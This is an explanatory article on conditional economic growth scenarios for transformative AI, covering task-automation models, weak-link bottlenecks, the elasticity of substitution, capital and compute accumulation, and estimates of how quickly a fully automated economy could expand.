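# Conditional scenarios of economic growth if transformative AI arrives

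## What a conditional growth scenario is

A conditional growth scenario is a projected path of an economy that holds only if its stated assumptions do. Economists and AI researchers have built a number of these scenarios for transformative AI, meaning AI whose economic effect would be at least comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. They assume that AI reaches some level of ability by some date and that businesses use it to a certain extent. Then they work out, usually with a mathematical model, what would follow for output, wages and jobs. Many of them do not estimate how likely the assumptions are to come true.

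A recent example is *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI company Anthropic. It models the US economy up to 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the economy is by then growing at about 15 percent a year. The paper counts management, professional, sales and office jobs as cognitive work. The International Monetary Fund expects US growth of 2.3 percent in both 2026 and 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). The two figures are compatible because only the IMF's is a claim about what will happen.

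### Forecasts and scenarios

A conditional growth scenario works out what a particular set of beliefs about AI would imply for the economy. Forecasts also depend on assumptions. The IMF's economists assumed an average oil price of $96 a barrel, a return of oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz by March, and some cooling of the boom in AI demand. But they chose those assumptions as their best guess, so if US growth comes in at 5 percent, their forecast will have been wrong. Korinek and colleagues write that their scenarios "are not predictions" and attach no probabilities to them, so growth that differs from a scenario would not make it wrong.

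Other fields have worked this way for a long time. The Federal Reserve (2026) tests large US banks each year against an imaginary recession, in this year's case one with 10 percent unemployment and a fall of about 30 percent in house prices, and it warns readers not to take the scenario as a forecast. In climate research, the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations' climate panel, reserves "forecast" for outcomes that the forecaster considers most likely and describes scenarios as alternative pictures of the future without stated likelihoods. It does require a scenario to be coherent and plausible, and plausibility is where people start to argue. When Anthropic showed its model to outside economists, some of them thought the extreme case was better read as a thought experiment than as a scenario, and others thought the modest case already understated what the data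 show, as the company recounts in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

Some authors attach probabilities to their scenarios. In *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, Korinek (2023) described one scenario of business as usual and two in which AI reaches artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI able to perform all tasks that humans can perform), after either five or twenty years. He gave each of the three a more than 10 percent chance. With a full set of probabilities, scenarios can be combined into a forecast, since expected growth is the sum of each scenario's growth rate multiplied by its probability. Suppose someone puts a 10 percent chance on 15 percent growth and a 90 percent chance on 2 percent growth. Their expected growth rate is 3.3 percent, which looks only mildly optimistic and matches neither scenario.

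In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put both kinds of question to the same people, including academic economists, AI company staff and forecasters with strong track records. All things considered, the median respondent in every group expected GDP growth of 2.5 percent a year for 2030. When asked to assume "rapid" progress, with AI ahead of humans on most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the economists forecast growth of 3.5 percent for 2050, and the experts as a whole forecast around 4 percent.

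That is still a long way from 15 percent, partly because the conditions are worded differently. Karger and colleagues described what AI *can* do, and reminded respondents that regulation, social norms or trouble with integration might delay its use. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI is being used. Slow growth is far more plausible if AI can do the work than if it is doing the work, so a reader who compares two scenarios without checking which one each assumes will see disagreement where there may be little. Experts do also disagree about AI's effects. When Karger and colleagues broke down the spread of expert answers about the long run, most of it came from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how fast AI will advance.

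A conditional claim is also harder to refute than a forecast. If AI is doing a tenth of cognitive work in 2030 and the economy is growing at 2.5 percent, the 15 percent figure will be untested because its condition hasn't been met. It would be wrong only if the condition were met and the growth didn't follow. In the meantime, anyone can check how many tasks AI can do, how many firms use it, and how much time it saves on each task. Korinek and colleagues expect such data to show over the coming years which of their scenarios is closest, but they say they can't rule out any of them yet.

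### Output and what produces it

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for changes in prices, and growth scenarios nearly always concern real GDP. Output comes from labor, which is the work people do, and capital, which includes machines, buildings, software and computers. The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers. In the United States, workers receive about 60 cents of each dollar of income, and the owners of capital receive the other 40.

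A production function is a formula that turns amounts of labor and capital into an amount of output. The simplest textbook version, with American shares, is

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

where Y is output, K is capital and L is labor. The remaining term, A, is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labor and capital combined. It rises when people find better ways of using what they already have. Labor productivity is a cruder measure, output per hour worked, and it goes up with better methods and also when workers simply get more machines. The think tank EIG (2026) puts its US growth through the 2010s at about 1.5 percent a year.

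The formula implies that output grows at roughly the growth rate of TFP, plus 0.4 times that of capital, plus 0.6 times that of labor. Korinek and colleagues compare their scenarios with a no-AI path, on which GDP grows by 2 percent a year in their model. TFP growth contributes one percentage point of that. The labor force grows by a third of a percent a year, contributing 0.2 points, and capital grows at the same rate as GDP, contributing the remaining 0.8.

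For the same formula to produce 15 percent growth, TFP would have to grow by almost 9 percent a year, even if capital kept pace with output. It has grown by about 1 percent a year since the Second World War, and no one has explained how ordinary inventions could raise it that much. The scenarios with very fast growth assume that AI changes the formula itself by letting machines, which investment can multiply, take over work that previously needed people.

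### Growth rates and levels

An economy that grows at an annual rate g for t years becomes (1 + g)^t times as large and doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. The effect of a few extra percentage points of growth is easy to underestimate.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 14 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 8.1 |
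| 30% | 2.6 | 51 |

The bottom row shows the threshold that much of the literature uses for "explosive growth". Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, used the term for growth of world output above 30 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, kept the threshold but required output to be 30 percent above its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a catastrophe would not count. Other writers call growth explosive when its rate keeps rising, whatever the level.

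The right-hand column assumes that the rate lasts for fifteen years, and a growth rate in a scenario often carries no such promise. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme case the 15 percent refers to the twelve months before the start of 2030, where the model stops. Nearly all of the acceleration comes after 2027, so GDP at that point is only 32 percent above the no-AI path. (They also state growth in logarithms. Their exact figure of 15.4 corresponds to about 16.6 percent in the ordinary sense, which is why Anthropic gives a doubling time of 4.5 years and not the five in the table.)

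A limited gain in GDP can also produce a spell of very fast growth if it arrives quickly enough. Suppose AI makes the economy 20 percent larger than it would have been and then adds nothing further. Spread over twenty years, that gain adds a little under one percentage point to annual growth, which most people would barely notice. Over four years it adds nearly five points, and then growth drops back to where it was. The speed of automation therefore matters a great deal for growth even where it makes no difference to how rich the economy eventually becomes. Erdil and Besiroglu make this argument in reply to economists who expect AI to bring a limited, one-time gain.

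Past growth has been remarkably steady. Wynne and Derr's *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* finds that US GDP per person has grown about 1.9 percent a year since 1870, through two world wars and the Great Depression. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) likewise finds roughly 2 percent for 150 years. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, computers and the internet all arrived in that time, apparently without changing the long-run rate. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that the economy may have needed all of those inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent. If so, AI could be the next invention that sustains that rate.

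Davidson looks at the past 10,000 years, over which the growth of world output has sped up enormously, making 2 percent a recent and historically fast rate. He attributes the acceleration to a feedback loop that operated for most of that time, in which more output supported more people, who then produced more output and more ideas. In his account, the loop ended when richer families began having fewer children. The 150-year record is good evidence about economies in which investment can add machines but not workers. One of the main disagreements among modelers is whether it tells us much about an economy where investment can add the equivalent of workers.

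### From AI to GDP

The scenarios differ in dozens of details, but three inputs matter most. The first is timing, the date at which AI becomes capable of a given kind of task. Korinek's two AGI scenarios from 2023 differ only in this input. The second is the automation share, the fraction of tasks that machines do instead of people. This figure depends on which tasks are counted, since half of cognitive work is less than a third of all work. The third is whatever stays scarce. If some necessary tasks still need a person, a permit, or a machine that takes years to build, they limit what the rest of the economy can do with cheap intelligence. Economists call such a task a bottleneck or weak link. In Jones's example, a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion very quickly.

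The chain from these inputs to GDP is roughly: date of capability → tasks within AI's reach → tasks AI actually does → output from the same workers and machines → new investment and research → GDP. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme case, half of all tasks in the economy are within AI's reach by 2030. People use it 60 percent of the time when they could, so it takes part in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent of all work, which is equivalent to nearly half of cognitive work. Productivity in that 30 percent more than doubles, but GDP does not come close to doubling because the economy still needs the other 70 percent of work, such as bathing a patient, which goes on much as before. Higher returns then draw in more capital, which raises output further, and faster research adds a little more, bringing the total to the 32 percent.

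Changing any one link changes the answer, and most disputes about AI and growth come down to somebody's doubts about one particular arrow.

### How the exercise arose

In 1998, Joseph Zeira published a model of growth in which machines take over one task after another. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied the idea to AI and asked under what conditions growth would stay steady, speed up or become explosive. The paper was included in a 2019 book from the National Bureau of Economic Research's first conference on the economics of AI, held in 2017. It is theoretical and gives no dates. Aghion and colleagues wrote that the result depends on detailed assumptions about the pace of automation, and that economists did not yet know enough to make them.

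Later work largely tried to make those assumptions anyway and put numbers on them. Davidson published a report on explosive growth in 2021. Erdil and Besiroglu, who found the earlier work valuable but mostly qualitative, tried in 2023 to estimate how much growth each proposed obstacle would prevent. Davidson also built a simulation in 2023 that links the economy to the computing power available for AI, and Erdil and others published a larger model in 2025. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, worked out how output and wages would change as AI masters increasingly complex tasks.

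At a Stanford conference in September 2025, the organizers asked economists to suspend disbelief and "start with the assumption that a technology like that exists", as Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek recall in their *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*. They meant AI at or above the level of the world's best minds in nearly every field. The models of 2026 rely more on data. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) measure how much of past American growth came from automation before asking what AI might add. Korinek and colleagues base the starting point of their three scenarios on surveys and usage records of how much people were already using AI at work.

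## Automating tasks and the limit set by what stays human

Most growth scenarios for AI use some version of the task model to link what machines can do to what an economy produces. In this model, output comes from many tasks, each done by either people or machines. Automation moves a task from people to machines. How much that raises output depends mainly on how essential the remaining human tasks are.

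### How tasks combine into output

Take a single task, such as checking invoices. If K machines and L people work on it, and a machine gets through a units an hour and a person b units, the amount of checking is

y = aK + bL

A machine's check is as good as a person's in this formula, so a business picks whichever costs less per invoice. If a person earns $30 an hour and checks ten invoices, while a machine costs $20 an hour and checks five, the person costs $3 an invoice and the machine costs $4, so the person keeps the job. The task moves to the machine once machines get good enough or cheap enough, or once wages rise far enough. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) points out that if machines that do all work can be built, however high the cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying, even if they never improve.

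The tasks then combine into total output:

Y = [average of y^((σ − 1)/σ) over all tasks]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution across tasks, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Economists call the formula a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) function because σ is the same for every pair of tasks and at every level of output. Fuller versions weight tasks differently and multiply the whole by a term for general productivity.

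σ describes how businesses respond to relative prices. Suppose contract drafting becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to other work. If σ is 0.5, businesses use about 5 percent more of it relative to other work, so they spend less on it. If σ is 1, they use about 10 percent more and their spending stays the same. If σ is above 1, they spend more.

For growth, the important threshold is an elasticity of substitution between tasks of one. Below it, every task is essential, and an abundance of some tasks can make up for a shortage of others only up to a limit. An airline with free fuel and free aircraft, for example, still needs pilots. At exactly one, as in the textbook production function with exponents of 0.4 and 0.6, output still falls to zero if any task is left undone, but enough of the other tasks can make up for any smaller shortage. Above one, the economy could keep producing even if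 a task were dropped entirely.

### The ceiling

At σ = 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the task outputs y, or one divided by the average of 1/y. If 100 workers are spread evenly over 100 equally important tasks and each produces one unit, output is 1. If machines then do half of the tasks for free and in unlimited amounts, 1/y drops to zero for those tasks, so the average falls to 0.5 and output doubles to 2. The fifty displaced workers move to the fifty remaining tasks, which now have two workers each, and output doubles again to 4. It can't go higher unless people get better at the remaining tasks or machines take over more of them.

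With σ close to zero, output equals the amount of the scarcest task. Free machine work then adds nothing by itself. Output only doubles, and the whole gain comes from moving workers to the tasks that remain human. At σ = 1, an unlimited supply of even one task would make output unlimited.

In general, if a share f of tasks becomes free and σ is below one, output per worker rises at most by a factor of

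(1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ))

| Share of tasks that becomes free | σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| Half | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 16 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 100 million |

People who argue that bottlenecks will keep growth modest are usually thinking of the upper rows. In the bottom row, human labor still sets a limit, but the limit is so high that energy, land or something else would probably run short first.

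Real machines aren't free, and the economy approaches the ceiling slowly as they improve. With f and σ still at 0.5, output rises by 37 percent if AI makes people twice as productive in half of all tasks. If it makes them ten times as productive in those tasks, output reaches 2.3 times today's level, and a hundredfold improvement brings it to 3.3 times. Going from a hundredfold improvement to an infinite one adds less than an amount equal to today's output.

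The formula assumes that displaced workers move to new jobs at once and do them as well as the people already there, so its ceiling is too high for periods shorter than roughly a career. It also leaves out capital in the human tasks, which tends to make the ceiling too low, because a richer economy would give nurses and electricians better equipment. It ignores any effect of AI on research and keeps the list of tasks fixed. Jones and Tonetti point out that adding a new task to a model like this can easily lower output, because the task can become another bottleneck. They therefore treat an invention as a new way of doing an old task, such as using a tractor to till soil.

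### One-time gains and lasting growth

The ceiling limits the level of output. If half of all tasks become free over ten years and σ is 0.3, growth can average about 10 percent a year for that decade, but then it drops back, as after any one-time gain. Better machines for the same tasks can't raise growth again, because those tasks already cost next to nothing.

For faster growth to last, f has to keep rising. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, the ceiling rises at a rate of about x/(1 − σ). Moving from 50 to 55 percent automation therefore raises the ceiling more than moving from 10 to 15 percent, because the first removes a tenth of the remaining human tasks and the second removes an eighteenth. With σ at 0.3, machines would have to take over about 7 percent of the remaining tasks every year to produce 10 percent annual growth in this way.

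Aghion, Jones and Jones showed in 2017 that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth can settle at a steady rate. This is one possible explanation for why American growth stayed at about 2 percent through 150 years of automation. They connected the result to Baumol's cost disease. Tasks that improve quickly become cheap, so a growing share of total spending goes to tasks that improve slowly, and these come to largely determine how fast the whole economy grows.

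The same paper distinguished two kinds of runaway growth, or singularity. Fully automating production can cause the first, in which the growth rate keeps rising but output is finite at every date. Automating research as well can cause the second, in which output becomes infinite at a particular date. If σ is below one, a single group of essential tasks that nobody can automate or improve is enough to prevent both.

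At 100 percent automation, human tasks no longer limit output, which depends only on machines that investment can multiply. Full automation also reverses the long-run outcome for labor income. If a few essential tasks stay human for good, nearly all income eventually goes to the people who do them, because everything else is almost free. If none do, the labor share falls to zero. Even so, an economy that stops at 97 percent automation and one that reaches 100 percent may look alike for a very long time.

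### Weak links in the American record

To measure how quickly machines took over tasks in the past, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks for several parts of the US economy and estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. The estimated automation share for the private business sector as a whole rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, with machines taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. The lists contain only tasks that already existed around 1950, so the 81 percent can't be compared with a claim that AI could do half of today's work.

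Machines' productivity on tasks they already performed grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity. Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if machines had improved just as quickly but had never taken on a new task after 1950. At least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened. As machines kept improving, the economy would have approached a ceiling, and further improvements would have added little.

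These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of the pace of automation. If the true pace was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. In the January draft of their paper, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

The second half of the paper simulates the future from 2020, with σ at 0.3. The model also automates research, so new ideas and automation speed each other up. The simulation runs at two speeds. In the slow version, machines keep improving at the pace of the private business sector since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. The results look the same for the next 75 years whether 3 percent of tasks stay human forever or machines eventually do everything.

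In the fast version, machines across the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The model includes no limits on land or energy. In slides from May, Jones raised the growth rates on this path to 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040, and labeled it "Moore's Law everywhere".

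The fast version starts with growth of 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the usual US rate, so the real economy was off that path from the start. It is safer to read the result as a length of time rather than as a set of dates. About forty years pass between when machines everywhere begin to improve like computers and when the last weak links stop mattering. If that improvement began in 2030, the explosion would come around 2070.

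The slow path has also changed between versions. Jones and Tonetti's January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), set σ at 0.5, and growth in their main case eventually exploded. The March version sets σ at 0.3, and growth in the corresponding case instead climbs very slowly toward 19 percent a year. The gain in income by 2060 changed much less, from 19 percent to 13 percent. The model's projections for the next few decades are therefore fairly stable as long as automation continues at its historical pace, but its projections for the distant future depend on the choice of σ.

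In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an essay for a wider audience, Jones argues that growth will accelerate only once AI has automated the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. Software, for example, makes up about 2 percent of GDP, and by Jones's rule of thumb an infinite supply of it would make the country about 2 percent richer. That rule holds when σ is close to 0.5. At 0.3 the gain is less than 1 percent.

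The calculation for all cognitive work is more surprising. Jones and Tonetti assume that it accounts for a third of GDP, make it infinitely productive, and find that GDP rises by only about 18 percent. In the published version of Jones's essay, as Conversable Economist reports, cognitive labor is half of all inputs, and replacing it raises GDP by 19 percent. (That is what the same formula gives for one half if σ is 0.2.)

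These numbers are low partly because the calculation holds the rest of the economy fixed, so the people who used to do the cognitive work don't go on to do anything else. If they moved into the remaining tasks, as in the ceiling formula, the gain would be up to 78 percent from freeing a third of tasks at σ = 0.3, and up to 138 percent from freeing half of them at σ = 0.2. Few accountants will become electricians in a year or two, so the low figures may be reasonable for the short run, but they are a poor guide to fifteen years or more.

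### How low is σ?

The gain in GDP depends heavily on σ. In Jones and Tonetti's slides, infinitely productive cognitive work, taken as a third of GDP, raises GDP by 14 percent if σ is 0.25, 50 percent if it is 0.5, and 238 percent if it is 0.75.

Jones and Tonetti have no direct measurement of σ across tasks, so they rely on estimates of how easily businesses substitute capital for labor. They cite a 2022 meta-analysis in which Gechert and colleagues argue for an average of 0.3, work by Oberfield and Raval that finds 0.5 to 0.7, and a 2025 study by Young that finds 0.4 to 0.5. When machines get cheaper, businesses use more of the tasks that machines already do, which is what σ describes, but they also automate more tasks. The estimates include both responses, and the second makes substitution look easier, so σ itself should be lower than the estimates.

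Computers provide a different kind of evidence. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. If σ were above one, the share of income going to the owners of computers should have soared. According to Jones and Tonetti, it rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent of output in the private business sector during the dot-com boom, and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. We would expect this pattern when one input becomes extremely abundant but the inputs it works with do not. However, the data were released in 2024 and miss most of the boom in AI investment.

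This evidence makes a value below one very likely but doesn't determine the exact number. Jones and Tonetti lowered theirs from 0.5 in January to 0.3 in March. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to them in July, gives their value as 0.2. The published estimates are compatible with all three. If half of all tasks became free, the ceiling would be between 2.4 and 4 times today's output, depending on which of these values is right.

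A more basic objection is that estimates from the past can't apply to a technology that does nearly everything. This has some force, because nobody has observed an economy in which most human work became free, and σ may not stay constant as an economy approaches that point. But in at least one case, computing power, an input became millions of times more plentiful and the weak-link pattern held up well. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks that much of the disagreement between the two groups comes from how seriously economists take weak links.

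I would not expect the history of computers to reveal how many tasks AI will take over, however.

Computers became vastly better at a limited set of tasks, and people kept doing the work around them. AI that also does the surrounding work raises the automation share, f. A low σ does not limit f, because machines could become perfect substitutes for people in every task even if the tasks stay as hard to substitute for one another as they are today.

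In a post, Bayesian Investor accepts Jones and Tonetti's model but disputes its inputs, arguing that σ stops mattering for human labor once the weak links are no longer human. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work likely to stay human for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. The main evidence in the post is AI's rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks, which Bayesian Investor extends to physical work using two papers on robot dexterity. That extension is the most doubtful step in the argument, and almost the whole difference between the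 two forecasts depends on it.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's work with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

Some tasks may stay human because customers want a person to do them, even if machines could. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sports, the arts and religious services. Bayesian Investor replies that such tasks won't hold back the production of everything else, which is probably true of factories and power plants. But real GDP growth weights each product's growth by its share of spending. If σ is below one and people spend a growing share of their income on human services, measured growth slows toward the rate at which those services improve, no matter how quickly factories multiply. In their simulations with permanent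 human tasks, Jones and Tonetti set that rate at 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose by introspection.

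## How fast machines and compute can accumulate

Even if machines could do every task in the economy, building them would take steel, chips, electricity and construction crews, all of which have to come out of what the economy already produces. Growth after full automation therefore depends on how much an economy invests and how quickly the investment pays off.

### Why adding machines isn't enough today

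Suppose a country invests a fraction s of its output Y each year, and a fraction δ (delta) of its capital K wears out. The capital stock then changes by sY − δK over the year. Dividing by K gives its growth rate:

g = s × (Y/K) − δ

A rich country might invest 25 percent of its output, hold capital worth 3.5 years of output, and lose 5 percent of that capital each year to wear and aging. Its capital would then grow by 0.25/3.5 − 0.05, or about 2 percent a year.

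That rate can't last if only capital grows. In the textbook production function with exponents of 0.4 and 0.6, doubling the capital stock raises output by only 32 percent, because a worker can use only so many machines. Y/K falls, so the same saving rate produces less growth. With no new workers and no better methods, the country in this example would grow by another 27 percent in total and then stop, because all of its investment would go to replacing worn-out capital. Even if it invested half of its output instead of a quarter, output would level off at about twice today's level. Real economies keep growing because their workforces grow and better technology makes each worker more productive.

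### When machines can do everything

An excavator that drives itself is useful even if every human driver is busy. Trammell and Korinek write the simplest case of full automation as

Y = AK + BL

Here A is not TFP but the yearly output of one unit of capital, and B is the yearly output of one worker. As machines multiply, the workers' part becomes negligible, Y/K settles at A, and growth settles at sA − δ. Nothing pulls it back down. With 5 percent depreciation, the formula gives these growth rates:

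| Value of capital | Growth if 25% of output is saved | Growth if 50% is saved |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years of output | 2% | 9% |
| 2 years | 7.5% | 20% |
| 1 year | 20% | 45% |
| 6 months | 45% | 95% |

The economy in the top row is fully automated, and at a 25 percent saving rate it grows no faster than a rich country does now. Full automation removes the constraint on growth, but growth is fast only if machines last and soon produce enough to cover the cost of copying them. Computers and robots may well lose 15 percent of their value each year, which would cut the 20 percent growth rate in the third row to 10 percent.

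Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, even if people still did all the research. The exceptions are economies that save almost nothing or whose machines are very slow to replicate. They also expect machines to improve faster. Inventors today profit most from making workers more productive, because workers are the scarce input. Once machines can replace workers, improving the machines becomes more profitable, so A rises and growth speeds up. People might save less as they get richer, but on the usual assumptions about how they weigh the present against the future, saving can't fall fast enough to cancel the acceleration.

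*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models another way to reach runaway growth, in which accumulating data lets machines take over more tasks. In the model, data or capital alone produces only limited growth, but together they reinforce each other until output becomes infinite at a finite date.

A common objection is that investment can't multiply land and other natural resources. These resources earn less than 5 percent of income, and Trammell and Korinek use a 5 percent share to show how little this would limit growth. In their model, long-run growth equals TFP growth divided by the share of income that goes to inputs investment can't multiply. That share is 67 percent while those inputs include labor, and 5 percent once land is the only one left. With TFP growth of 1 percent a year, long-run growth rises from 1.5 percent to 20 percent a year.

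However, if full automation arrived with capital still worth 3.5 years of output and saving still at 25 percent, output per unit of capital would improve by less than 1 percent a year, and growth would take about a century to reach 10 percent. Growth would accelerate much earlier only if machines were cheap from the start or improved much faster than technology has in the past.

Capital can also multiply before machines do every job, as long as machines can make more machines. Suppose they can, but consumer goods still need human labor, with the same exponents of 0.4 on capital and 0.6 on labor. If capital grows by 20 percent a year, consumption then grows by 8 percent. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in consumer goods is below one, labor productivity eventually limits consumption growth, however many machines there are.

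The saving rate may change as well. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live mainly on wages currently save less than people who live mainly on capital income, so the rate could rise if income shifts toward owners of capital. It could fall instead if retirees own most of the capital. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) adds that automation may reduce the need for workers' labor before it reduces the need for their savings. Until the income from machines is enough to finance their expansion, falling wages could slow the investment that replaces workers.

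### Growth at the pace of compute

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo measures the supply of machine labor in computing power. He assumes that AI can do any work if it has enough compute, including physical work through machines it controls, and that compute grows without limit. In his model, AI eventually takes over all the work that growth requires, such as producing energy, and from then on output grows at the same rate as compute. People may keep some of the other work, such as live performance.

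The model assumes the growth rate of compute rather than deriving it. By Restrepo's figures, the world's computing capacity grew about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or 29 percent a year. If that trend continued, an economy with AGI and plentiful compute would grow at the same rate. But chips and data centers are made from the economy's output like other capital, so the accumulation formula applies to them too. In the long run, compute can outgrow the economy only to the extent that chips keep getting cheaper.

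Computing capacity is currently growing much faster than the economy. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. This capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that pace, the number of virtual researchers would roughly match the US workforce after four more doublings, or a little over three years. Spending on all information-processing equipment was still below 2 percent of US GDP in 2024, which leaves room for several more doublings, but not indefinitely many. The 10 million figure is very uncertain because plausible estimates of the brain's computing power span four orders of magnitude.

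In Restrepo's model, the cost of compute also caps wages. Suppose the compute needed to do an engineer's most demanding work would cost $40 an hour. No employer would pay the engineer more than that. Wages therefore stop rising with output, so the labor share falls toward zero.

Restrepo argues that total wages in a competitive economy still end up at least as high as they were before AGI, because workers as a group could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Restrepo assumes that compute and labor are the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needs land or energy, its workers have to outbid the AI economy for them. Trammell and Korinek find that wages can fall in that case, and also when better robots attract investment that would otherwise have bought equipment for workers.

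The path to this outcome depends on whether automation is limited by compute or by what AI can do. If AI can already do the work but compute is scarce, total wages rise while automation gradually spreads. If compute is plentiful and AI learns new tasks one by one, each advance can suddenly cut pay for the people who did that task.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) divides inputs differently but gets a similar result. It builds on a framework developed in *Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024) to explain long-run growth. In this framework, all production requires physical action from hardware and instructions from people or software. Before transformative AI, human thinking is the bottleneck. Afterward, software can supply all the instructions and be copied almost instantly to existing hardware, so physical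 capital, including compute and robots, becomes the bottleneck and its share of income tends toward 100 percent.

The share that goes to AI software may rise sharply at first, but it eventually falls toward zero because software becomes abundant relative to the machines it runs on. Growiec and colleagues don't estimate how fast any of this would happen. In their framework, long-run output grows at the same rate as physical capital, so growth depends on how long a machine takes to earn enough to pay for a copy of itself.

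### How quickly an economy could copy itself

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses data on American industry to calculate the fastest rate at which a fully automated economy could expand with existing production methods. The US government's input-output tables record what every industry buys from every other, such as how much electricity and ore go into a dollar of aluminum. Other official data show how much equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out.

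The series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* contains the details. The table shows how the result changes as Binder adds one obstacle after another, in the case where factories run around the clock with normal downtime. (Binder uses continuous growth rates. These are the equivalent annual ones.)

| Obstacles included | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| None, and labor is free | 134% | 0.8 |
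| Cost of robots and computing | 120% | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 101% | 1.0 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 80% | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 38% | 2.2 |

Consumption makes the largest difference. In the first four rows, people reinvest everything, and in the last they still reinvest about half of what remains after replacing worn-out capital. Americans today consume about four-fifths of output, and most of their investment replaces old capital. If a fully automated economy invested 25 percent of its output, the 80 percent in the fourth row would fall to roughly 7 to 12 percent under the accumulation formula, depending on how fast capital wears out.

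Binder expects much higher saving, because companies and countries that reinvested less would soon fall behind their rivals. If two countries start out equal and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the output of the second after two years. This is a good reason to expect saving to rise, but it depends on rivalry and politics, which the input-output tables don't measure.

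Binder's figures also measure physical output and not GDP, which gives goods less weight as they become cheaper.

### Getting from today's economy to that one

Machinery accounts for 1.1 percent of US output, compared with 17 percent in the fastest-growing economy that Binder calculates. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift from the current US economy to that one, using the output of utilities, mainly electricity, as a rough measure of the economy's size. If people save half of output and new capital takes six months to come into use, utilities output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3 years. With 30 percent saving and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

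Electricity output would therefore grow by 11 to 17 percent a year at first. The 80 percent rate applies to an economy that has already shifted toward producing machinery and metals, so it is a poor guide to the first years after full automation.

The real shift would probably be slower than Binder's model suggests. Binder imagines a planner who knows from the start which industries to expand, needs no permits and faces no lawsuits. Real companies would need time to notice the opportunity, and they would bid up the prices of scarce machine tools and construction crews. Economists often represent these frictions as adjustment costs, which rise with the speed of building. Binder names two opposing effects. Early projects may take longer than later ones, but the economy may already have shifted some way toward making machines by the time AI can do all work.

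### Chips and robots

In a discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion* on the LessWrong forum, one commenter suggested that production of the most advanced chips might be the main bottleneck because it is very complex and takes years to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital such an economy needs, but had not studied the matter in detail.

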